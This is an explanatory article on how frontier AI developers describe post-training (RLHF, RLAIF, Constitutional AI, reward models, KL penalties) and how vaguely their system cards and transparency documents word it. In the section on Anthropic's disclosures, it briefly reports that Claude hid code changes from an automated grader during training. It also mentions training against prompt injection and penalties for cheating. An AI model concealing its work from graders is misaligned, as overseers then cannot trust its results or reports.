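# What "RLHF", "post-training" and "safety mitigations" mean in frontier AI disclosures

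## How a chat model is trained and where developers report it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as large language models, and their developers then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Developers describe this further training in documents that accompany a release, usually with a few broad terms such as "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), "post-training", "safety fine-tuning" and "safety mitigations". Each term can cover several methods. To work out which one a company used, a reader needs to know the usual stages of training and the kinds of document in which the terms appear.

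### Pretraining

A language model has a fixed design and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

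OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, the highest bracket on the form. It lists web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, material from commercial partners, and synthetic data, which is generated by AI models.

A pretrained model continues text plausibly. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers train the model further to close this gap, which is called post-training. The term covers all training after pretraining, whatever the method.

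### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt and an example response. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that the model now learns to predict the tokens of the response. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on software for this kind of training, gives the quantity that training reduces, called the loss:

$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\sum_i \log p_\phi(x_i \mid \text{inst}, x_{<i})$$

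Here $\phi$ stands for the model's weights, "inst" for the prompt, $x_i$ for the $i$-th token of the example response and $x_{<i}$ for the tokens before it. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the total loss, so the model's responses become more like the examples in tone, format and substance. If the examples refuse certain requests, the model learns to refuse them too.

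### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer supplies prompts without example answers. The model writes its own answer, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The grader can be anything that produces a score, from another trained model to a simple rule. RL needs only a way to recognise a good answer, so nobody has to produce one in advance, as they do for SFT.

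Modern RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues started from that difference. They wanted a method for tasks that people can judge but cannot demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a non-human shape. They trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, with no language involved. A person watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one.

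Having people score everything the agent did would have been impractical, since RL of this kind can need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a second neural network to the human choices and trained the agent to get high scores from that network. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it is hard to write a scoring formula by hand.

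### The InstructGPT pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. "RLHF" for a chat model literally refers to their procedure, which *OpenRLHF* describes as the "classic training" of large language models. It has three steps.

| Step | Data that goes in | Prompts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
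| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | Answers written by contractors | about 13,000 | A model that imitates the contractors' answers |
| 2. Reward model training | Contractors' rankings of several model answers | 33,000 | A separate model that scores answers |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | Prompts alone | 31,000 | The finished model |

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. Most of the prompts came from people using OpenAI's models through its programming interface, and over 96% of the data was in English.

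**Step 2, the reward model.** For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a modest amount of labour produced many records of which of two answers was better, called preference data. The reward model began as a copy of a language model. The researchers removed its last layer, which turns the internal calculation into token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

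The link between those numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula gives 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when they differ by 1.0, and about 88% when they differ by 2.0. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

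For each pair in the data, training computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the contractor's actual choice. If the contractor preferred A and the reward model scores A higher by 1.0, the loss is 0.31. If the model scores A lower by 1.0, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the weights more strongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

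The reward model reproduces inconsistencies in the human judgements it is trained on. Contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a complex task. They also wrote that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

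**Step 3, reinforcement learning.** The model from step 1 now writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. The quantity that training increases is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$E_{(x,y)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the answer that the model in training writes to it.
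- $E$ is the average over many such prompts and answers.
- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the answer, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights, which stay fixed during this step.
- $\pi^{RL}$ is the model in training. RL researchers call it the "policy", a usage unconnected with written policies on how a model should behave. $\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)$ is the probability with which it would write answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
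- $\pi^{SFT}$ is the starting model from step 1, kept unchanged for comparison.
- $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

If the model in training becomes ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain answer, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. With $\beta$ set to 0.1 for illustration, the answer's score drops by 0.23. The average of this logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, so the term in technical papers is "KL penalty". The algorithm that updates the model is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

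The penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates what people would choose. Training hard against it can produce answers that exploit its errors, scoring well even though nobody would prefer them. Christiano and colleagues had met the same problem in their work on games and robots, where collecting fresh human comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ouyang's team could also repeat steps 2 and 3, gathering new comparisons on the current model's answers, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

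The full version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* adds one more term to the objective:

$$\gamma \, E_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

This is ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text ($D_{\text{pretrain}}$), mixed into the RL step with weight $\gamma$. The researchers added it because RL had made the model worse on some public language benchmarks. Unless they specify otherwise, "InstructGPT" means the version with this term. So even the model that gave the label "RLHF" its standard meaning was trained partly with a method the label doesn't cover.

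The data for step 3 contained no human labels, so human judgement reached the model in that step only through the reward model. During training, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when a request was potentially harmful. They asked contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations, and left the harder design decisions to future work. RLHF moves a model towards whatever the judges prefer, so whether it teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests depends on the judges' instructions and the prompts they saw.

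Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. The main comparisons rely on contractors' ratings, but a separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

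Many developers have since broadened "RLHF" to cover almost any tuning that draws on judgements of a model's answers, including judgements made by an AI model.

### The documents

Outside readers learn about a model mainly from its system card, a document that the developer publishes with the model to report its training, tests and safeguards. Some developers still use the older name "model card", which can mean the same thing. For example, the "Model Card" entry in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) leads to the company's page of system cards. A technical report is closer to a research paper and mainly describes how the developer built the model. Some developers publish one instead of a system card or alongside it.

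Anthropic also publishes risk reports. According to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a system card comes out with each model and discusses that model's capabilities, safeguards and deployment decisions, while a risk report appears on its own schedule and covers all the company's models at once.

The public summary of training content is a newer type of document, a standard form that providers fill in under the European Union's AI Act. It covers mainly data and hardly any method. In the Opus 5 summary, Anthropic lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its types of text, but does not say who or what expressed the preferences. Anthropic also states that chats may be used in training when users send feedback through the thumbs buttons or otherwise allow it. In its form for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names three earlier GPT models as sources of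 synthetic data and says that specialised models may generate examples for purposes including instruction following and safety. The form does not give the order of training stages or describe a reward.

System cards are long but cover training only briefly. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists sections up to page 316, but the section on training data and process has only one sentence on post-training. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section "Model Data and Training" has three short paragraphs. The only training method OpenAI names there is reinforcement learning, which it says teaches the model to reason before it answers.

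The same card also describes training outside its main training section. OpenAI reports in a section on teenage users that it built new protections for under-18s into post-training, and in a section on prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) that it trained the model against an automated attacker. A section titled "Alignment Values Training" starts on page 20 of the printed card, fourteen pages after the training section. Other cards refer to earlier documents. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* of December 2025, which covers GPT-5.2, describes the company's safety mitigation approach as "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

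This is partly because a system card supports a decision to release a model, and the evidence for that decision is mostly test results and safeguards. Commercial incentives probably matter as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. It found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, and are most opaque about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The size of the drop is uncertain because the indicators and the set of companies changed between editions, but the index also found that some companies had stopped disclosing facts they once published.

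IBM scored 95, which suggests that a commercial developer can disclose this much. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Based on the pattern of scores, Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little reason to aim for a high rank. The companies have not given this explanation themselves.

The Claude Fable 5.1 card, for example, describes the model as having undergone "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining, aimed at behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written policy for the model. That description would fit the InstructGPT pipeline, if the contractors ranked answers with the constitution in front of them. It would also fit a pipeline in which a model writes example answers that follow the constitution and the developer uses them for supervised fine-tuning, with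 no human comparisons and no reward model. Readers have to infer the pipeline from this sentence and from clues such as a later mention of crowd workers who do "preference selection". That mention makes some use of human comparisons likely, but it does not show what Anthropic trained on them or how much they counted.

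## Reading the sentence about training and comparing it with earlier releases

A single sentence on post-training, like the one for Claude Fable 5.1, could describe several different training pipelines. Readers can still learn from it by separating what the developer states from what the developer leaves unspecified, and then comparing it with the equivalent sentences for earlier models.

### Copying out and marking the text

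The first step is to copy out every sentence about training, including those outside the training section. Searching for "train", "fine-tun", "reinforcement", "feedback", "preference", "reward" and "grad" finds most of them. Readers should also note the version, because developers edit cards after publication. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026 and revised its alignment section six days later, partly to explain how some tests related to training. Anthropic rewrote the description of one safeguard in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after release.

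The next step is to mark the open-ended words. On its Transparency Hub, a web page with a short summary of each model, Anthropic (2026) reports training Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released together in May 2025 as Claude 4, with "a variety of techniques including human feedback", Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of having a model criticise, revise and compare answers according to written principles. The word "including" leaves open whether Anthropic used other techniques. Anthropic introduces the principles with "such as" and gives only one example, the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the other principles remain unknown.

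Verbs need the same attention. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the model's training used reinforcement learning techniques that "can leverage" data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. Strictly, this means only that the techniques are able to use such data, though Google probably means that it did use it. Google's wording is weaker still in its answers to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, reproduced in the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Google describes its recipes for generating some training data as "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI", which could mean that it kept most of the original method or very little of it.

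The reader can then list what the developer names, what it describes, and what it leaves out. For Claude 4, Anthropic names three techniques. It describes only their aim (helpful, honest and harmless responses) and one source of principles. It leaves out the order of the techniques, their relative weight, and whether the human feedback consisted of comparisons, corrections or something else. The sentence doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so a reader who writes "Anthropic used RLHF on Claude 4" is adding a claim that the sentence doesn't make.

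### Five questions for each sentence

Five questions cover most of what a reader needs to know about a training method:

1. **Who judged the answers?** People, AI models or both can do it. "Feedback" alone does not settle the matter.
2. **What produced the reward?** In reinforcement learning the score can come from a reward model, a fixed rule, a prompted model or an automatic test.
3. **What data did the developer use?** It may have trained on comparisons of answers, on demonstrations, or on texts that set out a policy.
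4. **Which stage did the work?** The developer can shape the same behaviour in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.
5. **Which protections lie outside the model?** A classifier can block a request without any change to the model's weights.

It helps to record each answer as stated, implied or absent, with the words that support it. For the Claude 4 sentence, the stated answer to the first question is people. A model is also implied, because Constitutional AI relies on a model's judgements. The sentence doesn't describe the reward. The data included written principles and human feedback, but the form of the feedback is unknown. The stage was some point after pretraining. Anthropic's summary for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) was more specific, placing Constitutional AI "during reinforcement learning". The Claude 4 sentence doesn't mention protections outside the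 model, which Anthropic covers elsewhere in its documents.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Models are easy to compare in the Transparency Hub because Anthropic uses the same headings for each one. The table is based on the hub's October 2, 2026 version.

| Model | Release | Methods that Anthropic names | Contractors listed as a data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Human feedback; Constitutional AI | Yes |
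| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Human feedback; Constitutional AI; training of character traits | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | September to November 2025 | RL from human feedback; RL from AI feedback | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Reinforcement from human feedback and from AI feedback; training of character traits | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | Reinforcement from AI feedback; training of character traits | Yes |
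| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | "Post-training and fine-tuning" | No |
| Eleven models, from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Haiku 5.5 | April to October 2026 | "Post-training" | No |

Anthropic's description of its training changed between February and April 2026. Up to the 4.6 models, it named at least one kind of feedback. From Mythos Preview onwards, it gives only the goal of the training, an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution. The entry for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, uses the same wording as the entry for Claude Opus 4.7.

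Smaller changes came before the break. The training of character traits is missing from the entries for the three 4.5 models but returns in the 4.6 entries, where Anthropic links the traits to the constitution. Human feedback appears in the entry for Opus 4.6 but not in the one for Sonnet 4.6, released the same month. This could reflect a real difference in training, since a developer can train a smaller model largely on AI judgements, or it could be an editing mistake. Anthropic still lists data-labelling services and paid contractors among Sonnet 4.6's data sources, but contractors can write demonstrations as well as compare answers, so the listing doesn't show whether the model was trained on human feedback.

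The wording also differs between the hub and the system cards. Anthropic describes "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only "substantial post-training" in the hub entries for the same models. The training was the same, so the difference must be editorial.

### What a missing term can mean

A term can disappear from one release to the next for three main reasons: the developer dropped the method, kept it but stopped naming it, or rewrote its standard text for unrelated reasons. The third can occur together with either of the others.

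If Anthropic had dropped a method, the best evidence would be an explicit denial that it used the method. The hub contains a denial on another subject, where Anthropic states that it did not train Claude 3.7 Sonnet on prompts or outputs from its users and customers. Without a denial, a reader can check whether the disclosures still mention the method's inputs, since a company that no longer uses human comparisons doesn't need people to make them. If the company kept the method, other sections or separate documents should still mention it or its inputs. When a company rewrites its standard text, it usually changes several neighbouring sentences at once and then uses the same wording for very different models.

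Anthropic rewrote its description of training in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, changing the methods it names, the stated aim and the list of data sources. It now uses the new wording for both its most capable models and its smallest.

Anthropic clearly continued to use reinforcement learning. In the hub's entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026), it reports that during some training exercises Claude hid changes to code from the automated system that graded its work. Claude was therefore trained against a grader, although the sentence on Sonnet 5.5's training does not mention one. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also has a section on measuring the model's awareness of graders during training. Anthropic kept using preference data at least as late as Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), since it lists that data in the training summary it filed for the model under EU rules.

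The evidence for human judgement is weaker but still fairly good. In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic writes that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The Claude 4 card used the same words thirteen months earlier, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Someone revised the passage between the two cards, replacing a reference to Anthropic's Inbound Services Agreement in the last line with one to its procurement contracts. That editor kept "preference selection" and so probably considered it accurate, though it could be a leftover that nobody checked.

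A careful reader in mid-2026 can conclude that Anthropic used reinforcement learning and preference data, and probably still collected comparisons from people. These passages don't show whether RL from AI feedback continued in its earlier form, or how much any of the methods contributed.

### The statements for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini

OpenAI's main training passage for GPT-6 Astra mentions neither human feedback nor a reward model. Its central sentence names only one method, reinforcement learning, and its subject is "OpenAI reasoning models", so the claim is about a whole family of models. OpenAI adds that reasoning allows these models to follow the guidelines and policies it has set. This may mean that OpenAI trained the models on the text of those policies, or only that they follow such rules better when they reason before answering.

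OpenAI discloses more about training in other sections of the card. It attributes Astra's better alignment to several changes, including changes to the mix of pretraining data and to the grading during reinforcement learning. Under "Alignment Values Training", it explains that the model works through many varied examples of how the Model Spec, OpenAI's written policy for model behaviour, applies to real situations. "Working through" examples could mean imitating finished answers or responding to prompts in reinforcement learning. In a passage about a cybersecurity test, OpenAI says that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Such a penalty normally implies a grader that can detect them, but OpenAI doesn't identify the grader.

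One measure fits both answers to the fifth question. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more cautiously when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. The cautious behaviour comes from training, but the flag comes from a system around the model, so the label "safety training" would cover only part of the measure.

Google's wording has changed less than Anthropic's. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card, the post-training dataset "consisted of" vetted pairs of instructions and responses, human preference data and tool-use data. In the Gemini 3 Pro card of November 2025, it "included" instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. Unlike "consisted of", "included" allows for data that the card doesn't list. The later card omits tool-use data, but Google promotes Gemini 3 Pro for work as an agent and tested it on using tools, so it is very unlikely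 that Google stopped training for tool use. The omission almost certainly reflects a new way of sorting the data.

The Gemini 3 Pro card also has a list of mitigations, introduced by "include, but are not limited to". The first two, dataset filtering and "conditional pre-training", come before post-training. Next are supervised fine-tuning and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback", where critics are models that grade answers. The list ends with Google's written safety policies and protections in its products, such as safety filters. Google doesn't explain in the list how the training methods relate to the policies or to the filters, which are outside the model. It gave the Transparency Index the same list for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the list's presence in the newer card is weak evidence that Google wrote a new description for Gemini 3 Pro.

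Later cards in the series often refer to earlier ones. For training data, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* does too, but its sentence offers more information about the training data of "Gemini 3 Pro Image", a different model, and was presumably copied from that model's card. In a summary of training data dated July 2026, Google (2026) again lists instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and human-preference data. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, is the place to start for newer models. Its latest flagship entry is Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, 2026. The first thing to check in a newer card is whether it has its own training statement or refers to an older one.

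The following table puts the five questions to a recent statement from each company.

| Question | Claude Haiku 5.5 (Transparency Hub) | GPT-6 Astra (system card) | Gemini 3 Pro (model card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged? | No answer | No answer | People and "critics" |
| What produced the reward? | No answer | An unidentified grader that penalises cheating, among other things | Human and critic feedback, with no account of how it becomes a score |
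| What data? | General sources only, with none assigned to post-training | Examples applying the Model Spec | Instruction tuning, RL and human-preference data |
| Which stage? | Post-training | Pretraining data, RL and other post-training | Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL |
| What lies outside the model? | Automated filters for chemical and biological misuse | Classifiers and monitoring for misaligned behaviour | Safety filtering in products |

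### The narrow and broad senses of "RLHF"

"RLHF" is hard to place in such a table because people use it in two senses. In the narrow sense it means the InstructGPT procedure, and in the broad sense it means almost any tuning that uses human or model judgements of a model's answers.

If a developer replaced InstructGPT's 40 contractors with a prompted AI model that ranks the answers and changed nothing else, the method would still be RLHF in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense it would be RLAIF because no person compared the answers. If the developer instead kept the contractors but trained the model directly on their comparisons, with no reward model or reinforcement learning, the method would be RLHF only in the broad sense.

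Developers use "RLHF" in both senses. Anthropic listed RL from human feedback alongside RL from AI feedback for the 4.5 models, treating the human judge as part of the definition. In its answers to the Transparency Index, Google called the last stage of Gemini 2.5 Pro's training "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", but its next answer described the reinforcement learning as using both human and critic feedback.

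The broad sense of "RLHF" is convenient because the stages it covers look alike to an engineer. Human and AI comparisons have the same format, a developer can mix them in one dataset, and the later steps do not depend on where a comparison came from. But when the term is used only in the narrow sense, an outside reader knows that people made the judgements, a learned model turned them into scores, and reinforcement learning used those scores for training. The reader cannot recover these facts if the term is used broadly. The source of the judgements also matters for safety, because a model's judgements can have systematic errors that differ from those of people.

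The disagreement is about whether "RLHF" names a stage of training or a method, and a system card rarely makes clear which it means. It is safer to read the term broadly, as evidence only that some kind of judgement entered the training. The reader needs other passages to establish whether the developer used human comparisons, a reward model or both.

### What the Transparency Index asked

The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 calls for more precise information than the companies' own cards provide. Its first 20 indicators concern training data, and two others directly concern the training method. "Model stages" covers whether the developer discloses every step that substantially changes the model, and "model objectives" covers whether it discloses what each stage was for or how it altered the model. Each indicator scores one or zero.

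| | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Model stages | 0 | 1 |
| Model objectives | 0 | 1 |
| Data indicators met, out of 20 | 3 | 5 |

The assessors read the answers much as the method above recommends. Stanford CRFM withheld Anthropic's point for data processing partly because the word "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete. It withheld Google's point for data acquisition partly because of the phrase "for example". The assessors noted that Anthropic had described its training stages in earlier publications but had not made clear whether those descriptions applied to Claude 4. They also noted that Anthropic's past research on RLHF included instructions for the people who produce its data, but that nothing showed those instructions were still in use.

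However, a developer can earn a point on the index without answering the five questions, because the indicator rewards a complete list of stages, even if the terms are broad. Google earned its point for stages by listing three: data filtering and conditional pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF. The assessors accepted the last label even though Google's next answer added critics. The index's own sample answer also names "RLHF" as a stage without explaining it.

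The companies' answers to the index can be more useful than the scores. Google said that it uses existing models and tools to find prompts that provoke harmful behaviour, then revises the responses with a combination of automatic recipes and human intervention. Both people and models therefore shaped the examples for supervised fine-tuning, a detail missing from the later Gemini 3 Pro card.

### The case for broad terms

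Developers most often cite commercial secrecy as their reason for keeping descriptions general. Stanford CRFM records that Anthropic gave the same reply on most of the data indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google more often cites security, arguing that detailed reporting on datasets would help attackers poison the data or extract private information from it.

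Both arguments have some force for datasets, suppliers and labelling instructions, but they are much weaker for the kind of judge or reward. Knowing that people compared some of the answers doesn't enable anyone to poison a dataset. Anthropic named human and AI feedback in several releases up to February 2026, and Google still names human and critic feedback. Such facts could become more sensitive as competition increases, since it would help rivals to confirm that a leading company still relies on an expensive method. Neither company makes that specific argument in its answers to the index.

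Another reason to use a broad term is that it remains true when the methods it covers change, so a company can reuse it across many releases with less risk of publishing something false. Specific text can become wrong when it is reused, as with the stray "Gemini 3 Pro Image" in the Gemini 3 Flash card. But stable wording also hides the changes that readers look for when they compare releases. In practice, Anthropic's wording changed with almost every generation until April 2026.

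The best reason for using a short label is that training pipelines mix several methods. Anthropic told the index that each stage of its training has numerous objectives, which it does not list in full. This is plausible, since even InstructGPT combined reinforcement learning with ordinary next-token prediction, and current pipelines are probably far more complicated. A short label will always leave something out. Still, a developer could name the main stages and say who or what judged the answers in each, without listing every objective. Anthropic could do this for Claude in two or three sentences.

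## Who judged the answers: people, AI models or both

When a developer writes that it trained a model with "feedback", it means judgments of the model's answers. These can come from paid raters, subject experts, people using the product, or AI models that apply written principles. Different judges detect different things and make different mistakes, so readers need to know which ones the developer used and what it asked them to judge.

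### What each kind of judge can assess

A developer can instruct paid raters on what to reward, monitor their work and show the same pair of answers to several of them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) contrasts paid raters with users, who know their own subjects better but whom the developer can't supervise in the same way.

Even supervised ratings are noisy. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three raters judged each pair of answers for how engaging they were. Training on these ratings raised a reward model's accuracy by about four percentage points on pairs where all three raters agreed, but by about one point at most on pairs labelled by one rater picked at random, because those test labels were so unreliable.

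Experts can tell whether a medical or legal answer is correct, which a general rater usually can't. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) argues for AI judges in general but calls trained human experts the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. However, an "expert" may not be a specialist in the subject. The "expert annotators" in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another Meta paper, are people trained on the company's guidelines, and the paper doesn't state their professions.

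Users know what they wanted and often whether they got it. But clicking a thumb or heart icon doesn't explain the rating, and most answers get no rating. Han and colleagues report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. It is also hard for users to notice a confident factual error, or harm to somebody outside the conversation.

AI models can apply the same instructions to hundreds of thousands of pairs of answers. Lee and colleagues estimated that this cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. However, irrelevant details, such as which answer comes first, can affect a model's judgements. Lee's team therefore presented every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

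AI judges also agree with one another more often than people do. On 300 prompts in *TaP* (2025), AI judges agreed more than 90% of the time and human judges almost 80%. This agreement is useful only if the judges are right. Models trained on similar text can make the same error, and adding more of them as judges won't remove it.

### Constitutional AI

The best-documented case of people and a model sharing the work is Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. The researchers, at Anthropic, began with a model that they had trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. They wanted to make a model harmless without asking anyone to label harmful answers. Instead they wrote short principles, 16 for each of the method's two stages, supervised learning and reinforcement learning. The method has five steps:

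1. **Critique and revision.** The helpful model answered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. People had written 42,496 of them and a model had generated the rest. The researchers asked the model to criticise its own answer under a randomly drawn principle and then rewrite it, four times per prompt. In one example, the model first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. Its revision calls this an invasion of privacy and advises against it.
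2. **Fine-tuning on the revisions.** The researchers trained a pretrained model to imitate the revised answers from all four rounds. They mixed in the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts, so that the new model would stay useful.
3. **AI comparisons.** The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model received both, together with a principle, as a multiple-choice question. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to options A and B as the label, so a label could record a 70% preference for A as well as a plain choice.
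4. **A preference model.** This is the paper's name for a reward model. The researchers trained it on the AI comparisons for harmlessness and on human comparisons for helpfulness.
5. **Reinforcement learning.** The researchers trained the model from step 2 against the preference model, as in ordinary RLHF.

Crowd workers judged which answers were more helpful, and an AI model judged which were less harmful. The preference model learned from 318,127 comparisons, of which 135,296 (42.5%) came from people and 182,831 came from AI.

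That figure can mislead readers interested in safety training, because people supplied more than two-fifths of the comparisons overall but none of those about harmlessness. It also counts comparisons without measuring their influence. Human comparisons had already shaped the helpful model that wrote and revised the answers in step 1.

To test the models, crowd workers talked to two at once and chose the better answer at each turn. They judged the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained with AI feedback also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that".

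The test somewhat favoured the new method. When Anthropic collected its human comparisons on harm, it had asked workers only about harm, and they often rewarded evasion. For the new test, Bai and colleagues told workers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained the model's objections. The model trained on human feedback was therefore tested under different instructions from those used to collect its training data. With too much reinforcement learning from AI feedback, models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to harmful prompts.

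AI judges have been used for more tasks since 2022. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how their use spread from labelling pairs of answers to evaluating models and, more recently, to grading answers against rubrics during reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has also changed what it means by "constitution". In the 2022 paper, the word meant a set of brief instructions that the researchers had chosen ad hoc. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it means Anthropic's written policy for Claude. So a reader can't infer from the word alone that a model used principles to compare answers.

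The full term "Constitutional AI" is better evidence. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic cites the 2022 paper for it in a footnote. But the citation doesn't show that people still judged only helpfulness and the model only harmlessness. Bai and colleagues noted that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both qualities, but kept them separate to demonstrate the technique. Anthropic may have mixed the labels in any later model.

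### Tests of AI judges against human ones

Bai and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of changing the judge, since their method also added critiques and revisions. Lee and colleagues at Google isolated it a year later. They took answer pairs that people had already compared and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, compare the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS, by reinforcement learning. Human evaluators compared the resulting models with one that had received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

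| Task | What people measured | SFT only | With human feedback | With AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | How often they preferred it to the SFT model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | How often they preferred it to the SFT model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | Share of answers they rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Evaluators preferred the model trained with AI feedback to the one trained with human feedback 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Only the difference on harmlessness was statistically significant. Training on both AI and human labels did no better than training on human labels alone.

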